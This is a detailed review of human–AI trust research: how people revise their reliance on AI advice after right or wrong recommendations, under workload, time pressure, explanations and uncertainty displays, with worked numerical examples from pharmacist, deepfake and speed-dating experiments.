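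Love and colleagues suggest that reliance recovered only partly because how much people learn from a recommendation depends on what they already expected of the adviser. A user who has seen only accurate recommendations expects the next one to be close to the truth, so a single large error contradicts that belief. But a single accurate recommendation doesn't contradict a user's belief that the adviser is erratic, because even an erratic adviser is sometimes close.

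*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports evidence for a similar idea from an online experiment in which people tried to detect deepfakes, realistic fabrications made with AI. Some participants saw the AI's advice while they were deciding, and others saw it only after an initial evaluation. The advice improved detection, and its timing didn't affect performance. Computational modelling indicated that participants' trust changed during the task according to how capable they expected the AI to be, and that this trust affected how willing they were to agree with it.

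Expectations have the same role in the two-weight rule, where each update depends on the gap between the user's trust and what happened. With *p* at 0.10, a wrong recommendation lowers trust by nine points if it started at 0.90 and by five points if it started at 0.50. Two equally forgiving people can therefore respond differently to the same mistake. The deepfake experiment supports the general idea that expectations guide the updates, but it concerns agreement with advice and doesn't separate a wrong recommendation from a bad result.

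### Updating before and after feedback

Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, tried to separate what people learn when they see a prediction from what they learn when they find out whether it was right. They scanned the brains of 25 people who were betting on other people and on algorithms that predicted whether an imaginary financial asset would rise or fall each round. The probability of a rise drifted over time.

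A typical round had these steps:

1. The participant saw a face, which stood for a person, or an abstract pattern, which stood for an algorithm, and bet for or against its next prediction.
2. The screen showed the prediction that the asset would rise or fall.
3. After a delay, the participant saw what the asset had done and won or lost one dollar.

Each person or algorithm had a fixed chance of being right, between 30 and 70 per cent, which participants had to work out. On other rounds, participants predicted the asset themselves. Boorman and colleagues used these rounds to estimate what each participant would have predicted at any moment, and so whether the participant was likely to agree with a given prediction.

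The researchers compared several models of how participants formed their beliefs. In the feedback-only model, people count how often the predictor has been right. In the agreement-only model, they count how often it has matched their own view, as they might if they had no feedback. In the sequential model, they count whether the predictor agrees with them when the prediction appears, then count whether it was right when the feedback arrives. All three models start from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every level of accuracy as equally likely.

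The sequential model fitted best, with a Bayesian information criterion of 6,253 (lower is better), compared with 6,531 for the feedback-only model and 6,789 for the agreement-only model. All three models have one parameter per person, so extra parameters don't explain its better fit. The sequential model also fitted best when Boorman and colleagues replaced the Beta calculation with a simpler learning rule.

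To see what this means for trust, suppose a participant's belief has reached Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80, when the next prediction appears. The two models lead to different estimates:

| The prediction | Estimate if only correctness counts | Estimate in the sequential model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the participant's view and is right | 0.818 | 0.833 |
| Contradicts the participant's view and is right | 0.818 | 0.750 |
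| Matches the participant's view and is wrong | 0.727 | 0.750 |
| Contradicts the participant's view and is wrong | 0.727 | 0.667 |

In the sequential model, participants trust a predictor who disagrees with them and is right no more than one who agrees with them and is wrong. Agreement can be useful evidence of accuracy while the answer is unknown, as the agreement formula shows. Once the answer is known, a rational user in this task should ignore agreement, just as a doctor who knows that the advice was wrong should ignore the patient's recovery when estimating accuracy. The participants apparently continued to count agreement alongside correctness.

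Participants may have had a sensible reason to give credit for agreement. The researchers had told them that the people and algorithms were trying to track the asset, although each one's accuracy was actually a fixed probability. If an asset is likely to rise, predicting a rise is sound even when the asset happens to fall, so someone who gives credit for agreement may be rewarding a sound prediction that turned out wrong by chance. Boorman and colleagues suggest that participants thought the predictors were tracking the asset much as they themselves were. However, participants can't have fully worked this idea through, because a model that calculated the asset's behaviour and the predictor's ability jointly fitted much worse (7,044).

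The same reasoning may explain a conflict with the memory test, in which correct advice raised trust more when it contradicted the participant's first answer. That advice corrected a mistake, whereas a prediction about the asset that contradicted the participant's view and came true could look like a lucky guess. Participants also placed their bets before they saw the prediction, so it couldn't improve those bets.

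The evidence about when the updates happened comes from the brain scans. The bets can't show this, because a participant's next bet on the same predictor came only after both updates. When a prediction appeared, activity in several regions, including the right temporoparietal junction, varied with how surprising the agreement or disagreement was, given the participant's estimate of the predictor's ability. When feedback arrived, activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the lateral precuneus varied with how surprising it was that the predictor had been right or wrong. Both patterns occurred for people and for algorithms. These are correlations, but they are consistent with users beginning to revise their opinion of an adviser before they know whether it was right.

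Boorman and colleagues also fitted a version of the model with a separate weight for each of the two updates. This resembles the two-weight rule, but its second weight applies to agreement instead of the result. The weights differed between participants, and those who relied relatively more on feedback showed a stronger response to it in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The correlation was 0.58 for people and 0.48 for algorithms.

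In this experiment, the participant's own result was separate from the predictor's performance. For example, someone who bet against an algorithm won a dollar when it was wrong. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, followed surprising wins and losses, while activity in other regions followed surprises about the predictor's ability. This suggests people can process the two kinds of information in parallel. But none of the main models included an effect of winnings on the participant's opinion of the predictor, so the experiment doesn't test whether winning made people judge the predictor more generously.

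Boorman and colleagues found no overall difference in how strongly past predictions affected bets on people and on algorithms. A difference appeared only when they took agreement into account. People gained more trust from correct predictions the participant agreed with than from correct predictions the participant disagreed with, while agreement made no detectable difference for algorithms. Algorithms also lost more trust than people did after some wrong predictions. The paper's summary identifies these as predictions the participant agreed with, but one passage in its results identifies them as predictions the participant disagreed with. The estimated learning rates for each type of prediction support the summary.

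If that reading is right, users have more sympathy for a human adviser who makes the same mistake they do than for an algorithm that does. Boorman and colleagues speculate that participants saw the people as more like themselves. The people and algorithms in the experiment differed only in their picture and description, so their predictions can't explain the gap. But the sample was small, and the differences between people and algorithms for right and for wrong predictions were each barely statistically significant.

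## How workload, timing and explanations shift the balance

Checking a recommendation takes attention, time and information. A user who is short of any of these may judge the adviser more by results, and in the two-weight rule that shift changes where trust settles. On attention, *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration*, published in *Human Factors* in August 2026, examined whether cognitive load affects some of the pathways by which people update their trust during AI-assisted decisions but not others. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and anything done alongside it place on working memory.

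### What a selective effect would show

Suppose that users trust an AI 10 points less after a wrong recommendation than after a right one when the result is the same. Suppose also that they trust it 5 points less after a bad result than after a good one when the recommendation is equally right or wrong. Experimenters then give them a second task, such as remembering a string of digits. These invented figures show some of the possible consequences:

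| | Effect of the advice being right or wrong | Effect of a good or bad result |
|---|---|---|
| No second task | 10 points | 5 points |
| Load weakens only process-based evaluation | 5 points | 5 points |
| Load weakens both equally | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Load makes users turn to results instead | 5 points | 8 points |

If workload weakens users' judgment of the recommendation and of the result equally, they learn more slowly, but the balance between the two stays the same. If it weakens only their judgment of the recommendation, the balance shifts toward the result, and it shifts further if users compensate by paying more attention to results.

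To establish that load acts selectively, researchers have to show that it changed one effect more than the other. A statistically significant drop in the first column and no significant drop in the second would not be enough, because the second effect may be too small to measure well. In the memory test, the aid's correctness changed trust by about five points, while the result changed it by only 1.3. If the ratings were equally noisy, an experiment would need about 15 times as many observations to detect a halving of the smaller effect as a halving of the larger one.

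The timing of the second task also matters. Having to remember digits only while reading the advice can interfere with checking it but not with learning from the result, while having to remember them until after the feedback can interfere with both. If the feedback shows whether the advice was right, participants hardly need to check anything, so even a heavy load might have little effect on process-based evaluation.

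A clear selective effect would be good evidence that the two evaluations depend on working memory to different degrees. It would not show that judging by results is automatic, since people may be able to make an evaluation that takes some effort while doing a modest second task.

Such an effect also would not show that busy users have badly calibrated trust. In a task where good advice nearly always leads to a good result, a user who goes by results will still judge the adviser accurately. Going by results would mislead users in tasks where luck or their own decisions strongly affect the outcome.

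### Load and time pressure

An older experiment on trust between players fits the idea that load makes people react to the latest event. In *Effects of Cognitive Load on Trusting Behavior*, participants played a trust game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. The other player was a computer program that imitated a person. Some participants had to remember a string of characters or listen to a disturbing noise while they played.

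Both kinds of load reduced how much participants trusted their partner. Under load, the partner's last move predicted participants' behaviour better than their own earlier strategy did. But in a trust game, the partner's move also determines how much money the player gets back, so the experiment can't show whether participants under load were reacting to their partner's conduct or to their own result.

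A time limit and a second task may have different effects, because a time limit takes away the opportunity to check the advice, while a second task takes up working memory. In *Unveiling users' algorithm trust*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) use questionnaires and behavioural experiments to study time pressure, cognitive load and the objectivity of the task as separate influences on trust in algorithms.

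*Myslíme rychle, pomalu… a teď i uměle*, an article on the Czech trade site CIOtrends, describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. Participants solved logic puzzles alone or with access to a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set up the chatbot to give confident wrong answers to some of the puzzles. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot accepted its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent when it was wrong.

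In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had as long as they liked. The time limit reduced accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent among participants without AI. It also reduced accuracy among those with AI, but CIOtrends reports that the pattern of following the chatbot stayed the same. The broadcaster ČT24 reports instead, in *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, that when time was short people relied on the chatbot more and did not check its reasoning.

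We can't tell from accuracy which account is right, because people solve puzzles worse in a hurry whether or not they follow the chatbot's advice. If the first account is right, it may be because people were doing so little checking that a deadline had little to disrupt. People who accept four in five wrong answers without a deadline can't become much less critical with one. Similarly, the clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues accepted about half of the wrong recommendations both with and without a 45-second limit, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

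Motivation and feedback made more difference. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among those who received neither money nor feedback. The money may have encouraged them to check, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable, but the effects can't be separated because the experiment introduced both together.

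These experiments measured whether people followed the AI, not how their trust changed after each answer. A trial registered by Cao (2026), *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, will do the same. About 600 people in China and the United States are due to do eight reasoning tasks each with AI recommendations. The tasks will be easy or difficult, the recommendations will be right or wrong, and the main outcome is whether participants answer correctly.

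The design could show whether wrong recommendations do more harm when a task is demanding. But a difficult task takes up more working memory and also leaves people less sure of the answer, so it would be hard to tell whether load alone caused the harm. Asking people to remember digits while they answer avoids this problem because it adds load without changing the question.

### Advice alongside the case or after it

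Users may see the advice together with the case (a one-step decision) or only after making a first judgement of their own (a two-step decision). A first judgement gives them something to compare the advice with, which should make process-based evaluation easier. But it also commits them to an answer, which may make them quicker to dismiss advice that contradicts it, as the veterinary radiologists tended to do.

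Researchers have to be careful when they compare over-reliance in one-step and two-step decisions, because the usual measure for two-step decisions counts only switches to the AI's answer. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong recommendations, and users would make the same mistakes unaided in 20 of these cases. In a one-step decision, they accept 50 of the 100. In a two-step decision, they already agree with 20 and switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the other 80. They end up with the AI's wrong answer 44 times, which is only slightly better than 50, but the usual measure gives 24 out of 80, or 30 per cent.

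Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, tested a version of two-step advice in which the AI shows its answer only when it differs from the user's. They cite Yin and colleagues, who found that physicians engaged more deeply with advice and diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own diagnosis. But in the deepfake experiment, the timing of the advice made no difference to performance.

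Fifty licensed US pharmacists took part in Kim and colleagues' experiment. On each trial, a pharmacist compared a reference picture of the prescribed pill with a picture of the filled bottle, and accepted the bottle if the two matched or rejected it if they didn't. Each pharmacist did 100 trials in each of three conditions, in varying order:

- **Advice alongside:** the AI's assessment was on the screen from the start.
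- **Advice on disagreement:** the pharmacist decided first, and the AI stayed silent unless it disagreed. If it did, a message asked the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision.
- **No AI.**

The AI was a real image-recognition model that is normally right 98.5 per cent of the time. The researchers chose pictures that it tended to get wrong, which lowered its accuracy to about 79 per cent without altering any of its answers. After each trial with AI, pharmacists learned whether their decision and the AI's assessment had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

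Overall, the two kinds of advice moved trust by similar amounts, 6.1 points per trial for advice alongside and 5.6 for advice on disagreement. Whether the AI got the bottle right, the assessment right, both, or neither accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in trust updates, while the timing of the advice accounted for less than 0.1 per cent.

Pharmacists also reacted to mistakes more sharply than the people in the memory test. A wrong assessment changed their trust by 15.8 points on average, about five times the 3.0 points for a right one. If trust followed a simple tally of right and wrong assessments, the ratio would be just under four for an aid that is right 79 per cent of the time. Reactions became smaller by about 0.4 points with each further mistake.

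### Why a mistaken challenge cost the most trust

Timing did matter when the bottle was correctly filled and the AI wrongly judged it a mismatch. Kim and colleagues estimated the average change in trust in three situations:

| What happened with the correctly filled bottle | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The pharmacist accepted it, and the AI interrupted to disagree | −18.1 |
| The AI's mistaken assessment was visible from the start | −16.0 |
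| The pharmacist wrongly rejected it, and the AI silently agreed | −10.8 |

The AI made the same error in all three cases. When it interrupted, the error was hard to miss, and the pharmacist was asked to reconsider a correct decision. When its assessment was on the screen from the start, its red crosses may have drawn the pharmacist's attention to a mismatch that didn't exist, but they didn't contradict a decision the pharmacist had already made. When the AI made the same mistake as the pharmacist and didn't interrupt, it hadn't misled anyone. Kim and colleagues suggest that in that case pharmacists divided the blame between the AI and themselves.

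The pharmacists don't seem to have judged the AI by the result. They lost less trust when they shared its mistake, and so made the wrong decision, than when it mistakenly challenged them, even though those who resisted the challenge made the right decision. However, the analysis doesn't separate those who resisted from those who gave in. In the memory test, people lost the most trust when the aid had talked them out of a right answer, and this may explain some of the pharmacists' loss too.

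The memory test also gives some reason to doubt that shared blame is the whole explanation, because participants lost slightly more trust after making the same mistake as the aid than after rightly overruling it. But that aid always displayed its advice. The pharmacists may have been lenient in the silent case mostly because they hadn't seen the AI do anything wrong until the feedback appeared.

The differences are also less certain than they appear in the table. Pharmacists rarely rejected a correctly filled bottle, so there are few observations of the silent case, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −16.0 to −5.6. The 2.1-point gap between an interruption and advice alongside is better established but small, at 0.15 standard deviations. Pharmacists' own decisions determined when the AI interrupted, so the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. They also can't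 tell whether pharmacists minded the disagreement or the disruption to their work. Having the AI sometimes interrupt to agree would help separate the two.

Another problem with an AI that speaks up only to disagree is that people's trust changes most when the AI is most likely to be wrong. Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an interruption and 2.8 points after silent agreement. About four in five interruptions were mistaken, whereas the AI was almost always right when it stayed silent. Good pharmacists seldom need correcting, so an AI that contradicts them will usually be wrong.

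This can happen even with a very accurate system. Suppose a pharmacist is right about 99 per cent of bottles, the AI is right about 98.5 per cent, and their errors are independent. Over 10,000 bottles, the pharmacist makes 100 mistakes, and the AI challenges nearly all of them. It also challenges about 150 correct decisions, so only about 40 per cent of its challenges are right. A pharmacist who judged the AI only by its challenges would greatly underestimate its accuracy.

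In the experiment, pharmacists received feedback after every trial that showed when the AI had silently agreed with a correct decision, which earned the AI some credit. A pharmacy that installed such a system might not provide that feedback.

Kim and colleagues suggest that an AI could interrupt only when it is confident. In the same example, suppose that half of the mistaken challenges have low confidence, but only a tenth of the useful ones do. If the AI withheld all the low-confidence challenges, about 90 useful ones and 75 mistaken ones would remain, so more than half would be right. However, ten more mistakes would go uncorrected.

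### Explanations as help with checking

An explanation can make checking easier by breaking a recommendation into claims that the user can test. In both conditions with AI, the pharmacists saw four boxes for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. A green tick meant that the feature matched the prescription, while a red cross marked a mismatch and came with a description of what the AI had identified. If the AI marked the imprint as wrong, the pharmacist only had to read the imprint in the picture to check this.

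This kind of check is most useful where the AI is most likely to fail. In 93 per cent of its errors, the AI confused two medicines with the same colour and shape, so pharmacists could seldom catch a mistake by looking at those features. A display that showed only the word "mismatch" would not have helped them work out where to look.

Explanations can also raise trust without helping users check the advice. A user may take a detailed explanation as a sign of competence, much as people in the persuasion experiments responded to a credible source. Many studies find that explanations increase trust, but that result alone doesn't show whether users checked the advice better or were simply impressed. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Kompa and colleagues in which health professionals used a system that supported the diagnosis of balance disorders. Explanations raised their trust, while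 a version that gave only examination results led them to question the system's reliability, which is sometimes the right response.

An explanation that helps people check advice should make them more likely to accept right advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of right recommendations and 50 per cent of wrong ones without an explanation. An explanation that merely persuades them might raise these figures to 90 and 60 per cent. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the share of recommendations that people correctly accept or reject would rise from 74 to 80 per cent. The explanation would seem to have improved their judgement, although they would be following more wrong advice and would be no better at recognising it.

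An explanation may also change who feels responsible for a decision. A doctor who follows an AI that gives no reasons has to supply them. If the AI gives a detailed explanation, the doctor can point to it when the patient does badly, and might therefore check the advice less carefully and blame the AI more. Other people may still hold the human responsible. Participants who watched the course-planning conversation lost trust mainly in the human adviser, even when an AI had been involved.

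These examples all concern recommendation-driven support, in which the AI proposes an answer and perhaps explains it. In hypothesis-driven support, the user proposes the answers, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each. For the patient with headaches, the doctor might ask about migraine and a tumour, and the system would list what in the notes supports or contradicts each, without recommending for or against a scan.

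Hypothesis-driven support encourages checking because the doctor can't simply accept an answer. The doctor can judge whether the evidence was accurate, relevant and complete, but there is no single recommendation to mark as right or wrong afterwards. If the patient does badly, it is also harder to tell how much the system contributed. Heavy workload might undermine this kind of support more than a simple recommendation, because the doctor has to weigh several lists of evidence.

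### Showing how sure the AI is

An AI can also display its own uncertainty, which tells the user which recommendations most need checking. It also changes how much a mistake should count. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an AI's confidence figures are accurate or that it is right 60 per cent of the time whatever figure it shows. Each recommendation then changes the probability that the figures are accurate:

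| Confidence shown by the AI | If the recommendation is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Rises from 50% to 61% | Falls from 50% to 11% |
| 60% | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% |

When the AI shows 60 per cent confidence, the result is equally likely under both possibilities, so the user learns nothing from it about the confidence figures. The user can learn more from the result when the AI shows high confidence. Displayed confidence should therefore make some trust updates larger and others smaller, rather than simply raising trust.

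Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested such a display in the same pill-checking task. Thirty pharmacists did 100 trials with an AI that was right 82 per cent of the time. They all saw the four boxes, and half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was about which medicine was in the bottle. The chart showed the spread of probabilities across the model's 50 predictions for each picture. After each trial, pharmacists learned whether their decision was correct and whether the bottle had been filled correctly, then rated their trust.

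Pharmacists who saw the chart gained more trust when the AI approved a correctly filled bottle and lost more when it approved a wrong one. We would expect this if the AI appeared confident in those cases. However, the AI approved a wrong bottle in only two trials in the series, so each group of 15 pharmacists gave at most 30 ratings after such an error.

When the AI correctly rejected a bottle containing the wrong medicine, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart but fell among those with it, which is harder to explain. Perhaps the chart made the AI look unsure in these cases, so pharmacists thought it had reached the correct answer on weak grounds. If so, they were judging whether the advice was sound as well as whether it was correct. The difference between the groups shows that the chart affected trust but doesn't establish why.

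Kim and colleagues report that the chart increased trust at the end of the experiment (*p* = 0.04). That *p*-value is consistent only with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. A two-tailed test of the same data would give about 0.07. Even if the increase is real, it doesn't show that the chart improved calibration. The AI was equally accurate with and without the chart, so the increase could have moved trust closer to the AI's actual accuracy or further above it.

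### Handing over part of the decision

People without feedback rely on their own confidence to judge an adviser, so anything that makes their confidence less accurate also makes their trust less accurate. Cheatle and Banks (2026) had participants make diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of AI support for memory, such as keeping track of the facts, and for judgement. Handing over these stages, called cognitive offloading, generally made participants' confidence match their accuracy less closely.

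In the earlier example, a doctor with well-founded confidence could best tell a good AI from a weaker one on the cases they felt sure about, where the two AIs' rates of agreement differed by 24 points. If the doctor's confidence is unrelated to accuracy, that difference shrinks to 12 points, the same as across all cases, so counting only the sure cases has no advantage.

Offloading memory work to an AI can make its advice both easier and harder to check. If the AI keeps track of a patient's symptoms, the doctor has more working memory free to assess its recommendation. But the doctor may also lose some sense of which facts they know well and which they have overlooked. A system that frees memory could therefore weaken process-based evaluation, as could a second task that occupies memory.

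An AI's answer can make users more confident, and they may then rely on that confidence to judge the answer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments, not yet peer-reviewed, by Valerio Capraro and colleagues. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

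People working alone were right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for those who could consult the AI. Yet those with AI were about 2.5 times as confident. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people with it declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

A user with no feedback reasons in a circle, because the AI's answer makes them feel sure and they then take their agreement with the AI as a sign that it is reliable. A judgement made before seeing the advice should provide a more independent comparison, unless the AI has already shaped it by selecting the facts. In the final film experiment, participants became much less willing to admit that they didn't know, even though they saw the AI's answer without asking for it. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people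 more cautious but did not remove the effect.

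## When trust matches the adviser's accuracy, and when people over-rely

People can rely on AI advice too much or too little whether they update their trust by looking at results or by checking the recommendations. Which error they make depends on the task and on how much they can find out about the advice.

### From a trust update to a mistake

People who judge by results come to trust a poor adviser when most tasks end well whatever it recommends. Suppose the scan adviser overlooks the same warning sign in the notes of 100 patients, only one of whom has a tumour, and advises against a scan each time. A doctor who follows the advice and judges it by results will see 99 successes, while a colleague who rereads the notes will find 100 mistakes. The first doctor will probably still be following the AI when the patient with the tumour arrives. In the steady-state example, trust settled above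 the adviser's accuracy for the same reason.

Bad luck can make users trust a good adviser too little. Suppose another AI always gives sound advice, but 5 per cent of patients do badly anyway. If many doctors each follow it for ten patients, about 40 per cent of them will see at least one bad result, and about 9 per cent will see two or more. If these doctors judge the AI by results, they will trust it less than their luckier colleagues do. Their low trust may also last longer than excessive trust would, because a doctor who stops consulting an AI sees no more of its good advice, while one who trusts an AI too much keeps using it and will eventually see it fail.

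Checking the recommendation avoids these errors only if the check works. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and a doctor recognises a quarter of its mistakes and assumes everything else is right. Out of 100 recommendations, the doctor will notice five of the 20 wrong ones and so estimate the AI's accuracy at 95 per cent. More experience will not correct this estimate, because the doctor will keep missing the same share of mistakes.

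Errors that the user and the AI share also lead to over-reliance, because they look like good advice to the user. Lu and Yin warned that people may also rely too little on an AI that doesn't share their mistakes.

### What high and low trust do to decisions

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether high and low trust lead to different errors. Across their three settings, participants' trust at the start of a problem correlated positively with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and negatively with under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent at other times. Doctors with high trust accepted about three times as many wrong diagnoses as the rest.

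The researchers fixed the AI's recommendations in advance, so the advice did not get worse when a doctor's trust fell. Doctors who trusted the AI more were more willing to accept its advice in general, but neither high nor low trust helps a doctor decide which diagnoses to accept.

### Right on average, wrong about the case

Trust that matches an adviser's overall accuracy is therefore compatible with very different decisions. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, of which 80 are right, and four users all correctly believe that it is right 80 per cent of the time:

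| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Questions answered correctly | Over-reliance rate plus under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100% + 0% = 100% |
| Follows four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 68 | 80% + 20% = 100% |
| Recognises some mistakes | 72 | 8 | 84 | 40% + 10% = 50% |
| Recognises every mistake | 80 | 0 | 100 | 0% + 0% = 0% |

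The last three users all follow 80 per cent of the advice, which matches the AI's accuracy, but their scores range from 68 to 100 correct answers. The user who follows advice at random would get more answers right by following all of it.

The sum of the two error rates shows how well a user tells right advice from wrong. It is 100 per cent for anyone who can't tell them apart, however much advice they follow, because following more advice lowers one error rate by as much as it raises the other. It falls below 100 per cent only if the user follows right advice at a higher rate than wrong advice. Changing a user's overall trust can therefore exchange one error for the other without improving their judgement of individual cases.

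Which error matters more depends on the task. If a missed tumour is far worse than a needless scan, the doctor should order a scan even when the AI's advice against one is probably right. Ordering it doesn't mean that the doctor has underestimated the AI.

### Feedback and explanations in the speed-dating experiments

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues compared the effects of outcome feedback and explanations on how far people follow an AI's advice. They ran the same experiment with 800 participants from one online panel and 711 from another. As in Lu and Yin's experiments, participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date.

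Participants first gave a probability for each of 12 couples, using the pair's ages, their ratings of each other and how similar their interests were. They then went through the same couples again with a prediction from a machine-learning model that was about 79 per cent accurate, and could revise their answers. The first two couples were for practice. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of six groups, which combined two features:

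- **Explanation:** none, a chart of which facts mattered most to the model in general, or a chart of which facts mattered most for this couple.
- **Feedback:** none, or the actual result for each couple after the participant's final answer.

Ahn and colleagues call this outcome feedback, but it also let participants see how close the AI's prediction had been, so it served as correctness feedback too. A single date is still a noisy test of that prediction, because if the AI gives a couple a 70 per cent chance of wanting to meet again and they don't, the prediction may still have been sound.

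Like Love and colleagues, the researchers used the weight of advice to measure how far people moved towards the AI's answer. They left out cases where the participant's first answer was less than 15 percentage points from the AI's. Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44) and 0.27 in the second (0.10 to 0.44). The four estimates for explanations were smaller, at 0.09 to 0.15. Only one of them was statistically significant, and that result depended on which cases the researchers left out.

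Ahn and colleagues cite a possible reason from Hidalgo and colleagues, who suggested that people judge each other by their intentions but machines by their results. The experiments can't test this because the feedback showed the participant's result and the AI's accuracy together.

Following the AI more did not make participants much more accurate. Feedback reduced their average error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, where the effect was not statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues say the benefit was small because feedback also led to more extreme responses. Overtrust, their term for answers that went past the AI's own prediction, rose from 8 to 21 per cent of answers with feedback, and undertrust, their term for answers that moved away from the prediction, rose from 3 to 7 per cent.

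People may go past the AI's prediction for reasons other than too much trust. Participants who had just seen several dates end in yes or no may have started giving answers closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Such answers also scored better on the main measure of performance. If a couple has a 70 per cent chance, someone who answers 70 will be off by 42 points on average, and someone who answers 100 by only 30. In the researchers' analysis, the benefit of the advice kept growing until people moved about twice the distance to the AI's answer. But the participants' bonus depended on squared error, which would have favoured the answer of 70.

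In an exploratory analysis, participants who received feedback and followed the AI more on one couple tended to follow it more on the next. Ahn and colleagues interpret this as trust growing over time, but it could also mean that some participants consistently followed the AI more than others. The comparison between the groups with and without feedback is better evidence that feedback increased reliance.

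In the same analysis, participants relied on the AI less after they had moved towards one of its predictions and it turned out to be further from the truth than their own. Their error on the next couple also tended to be larger. Neither effect was statistically significant without feedback. We would expect both effects if an unlucky result causes under-reliance, because the AI was still more accurate than the participants on average. But the participants had also been misled, as in the most harmful pattern of the memory test, and this analysis can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of bad luck.

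### Expectations carried over from another task

People who use one assistant for several tasks may start each task with trust they formed on other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants did three tasks with the same simulated AI, in varying order. The AI was right on 30 per cent of grammar questions, 60 per cent of travel plans and 90 per cent of questions about pictures.

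Each task had ten trials. In each, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also estimated the probability that the AI would be right next time. This estimate can be compared directly with the AI's accuracy, unlike a rating from "not at all" to "completely".

Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their estimate of its accuracy was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was three to four points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time would begin the grammar task with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 45 per cent. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. That may be too strict, since an assistant's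 success at one task is some evidence of its general ability, but in this case success on the picture questions was a poor guide to the grammar task.

Participants also learned slowly. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked them what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. From their responses, the researchers calculated how firmly each person held their starting belief and how much each new AI answer should change it. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

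Suppose a participant starts the grammar task expecting the AI to be right 70 per cent of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of four earlier answers. After seeing three right answers out of ten, the participant should lower the estimate to (2.8 + 3) ÷ 14, or 41 per cent. A participant who updates at half the rational rate would lower it only to about 56 per cent, and would still expect the AI to be right more often than not, even though it is wrong on seven questions in ten.

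The more accurate participants believed the AI to be, the more often they let it answer. It is unclear whether their confidence in themselves also predicted reliance. According to the paper's abstract, more confident people relied on the AI less than others with the same beliefs about it, but according to the introduction, confidence did not predict reliance after accounting for those beliefs.

### When the quality of the advice falls

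Slow learning matters more when an adviser changes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested 131 people with a simulated image classifier that got worse partway through and then recovered. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or generated by AI. Half of the experiments took place in a laboratory and half online.

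All participants classified the images without help in one session and with advice in a second session on another day. The second session had nine blocks of 24 images. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time in the first three blocks, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent in the next three, and 90 per cent again in the last three. During practice, the shape sorters got feedback on whether they were right, but the paper describes none in the main task, so participants had to notice the decline for themselves.

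Participants' performance without advice corresponds to being right on about 68 per cent of images. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, then by the agreement formula they would agree with it on about 16 of 24 images at first, 14 when its accuracy fell to 75 per cent, and 12 when it fell to 45 per cent. The first decline would therefore be almost impossible to notice, and Peters and Scharlau detected no change in trust ratings at that point.

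The ratings did change by the end of the bad phase, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Trust fell and distrust rose according to its results and discussion, but its abstract reports the opposite. With the listed weights, the published coefficients would ordinarily mean that trust had risen, but they don't settle the matter.

Participants' ability to distinguish the two kinds of image fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 when the advice was bad, on a scale where 0 is guessing, then returned to 2.0 when the advice improved. After seeing many mistakes, they were no better at using good advice, but they had not abandoned it. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, where people saw the correct answer every time, reliance recovered only partly after a similar decline.

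Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the advice differed from their first-session answer, they switched to it 74 per cent of the time if it was right and 35 per cent if it was wrong. Since at least a day separated the two sessions, some would have changed their answers without any advice.

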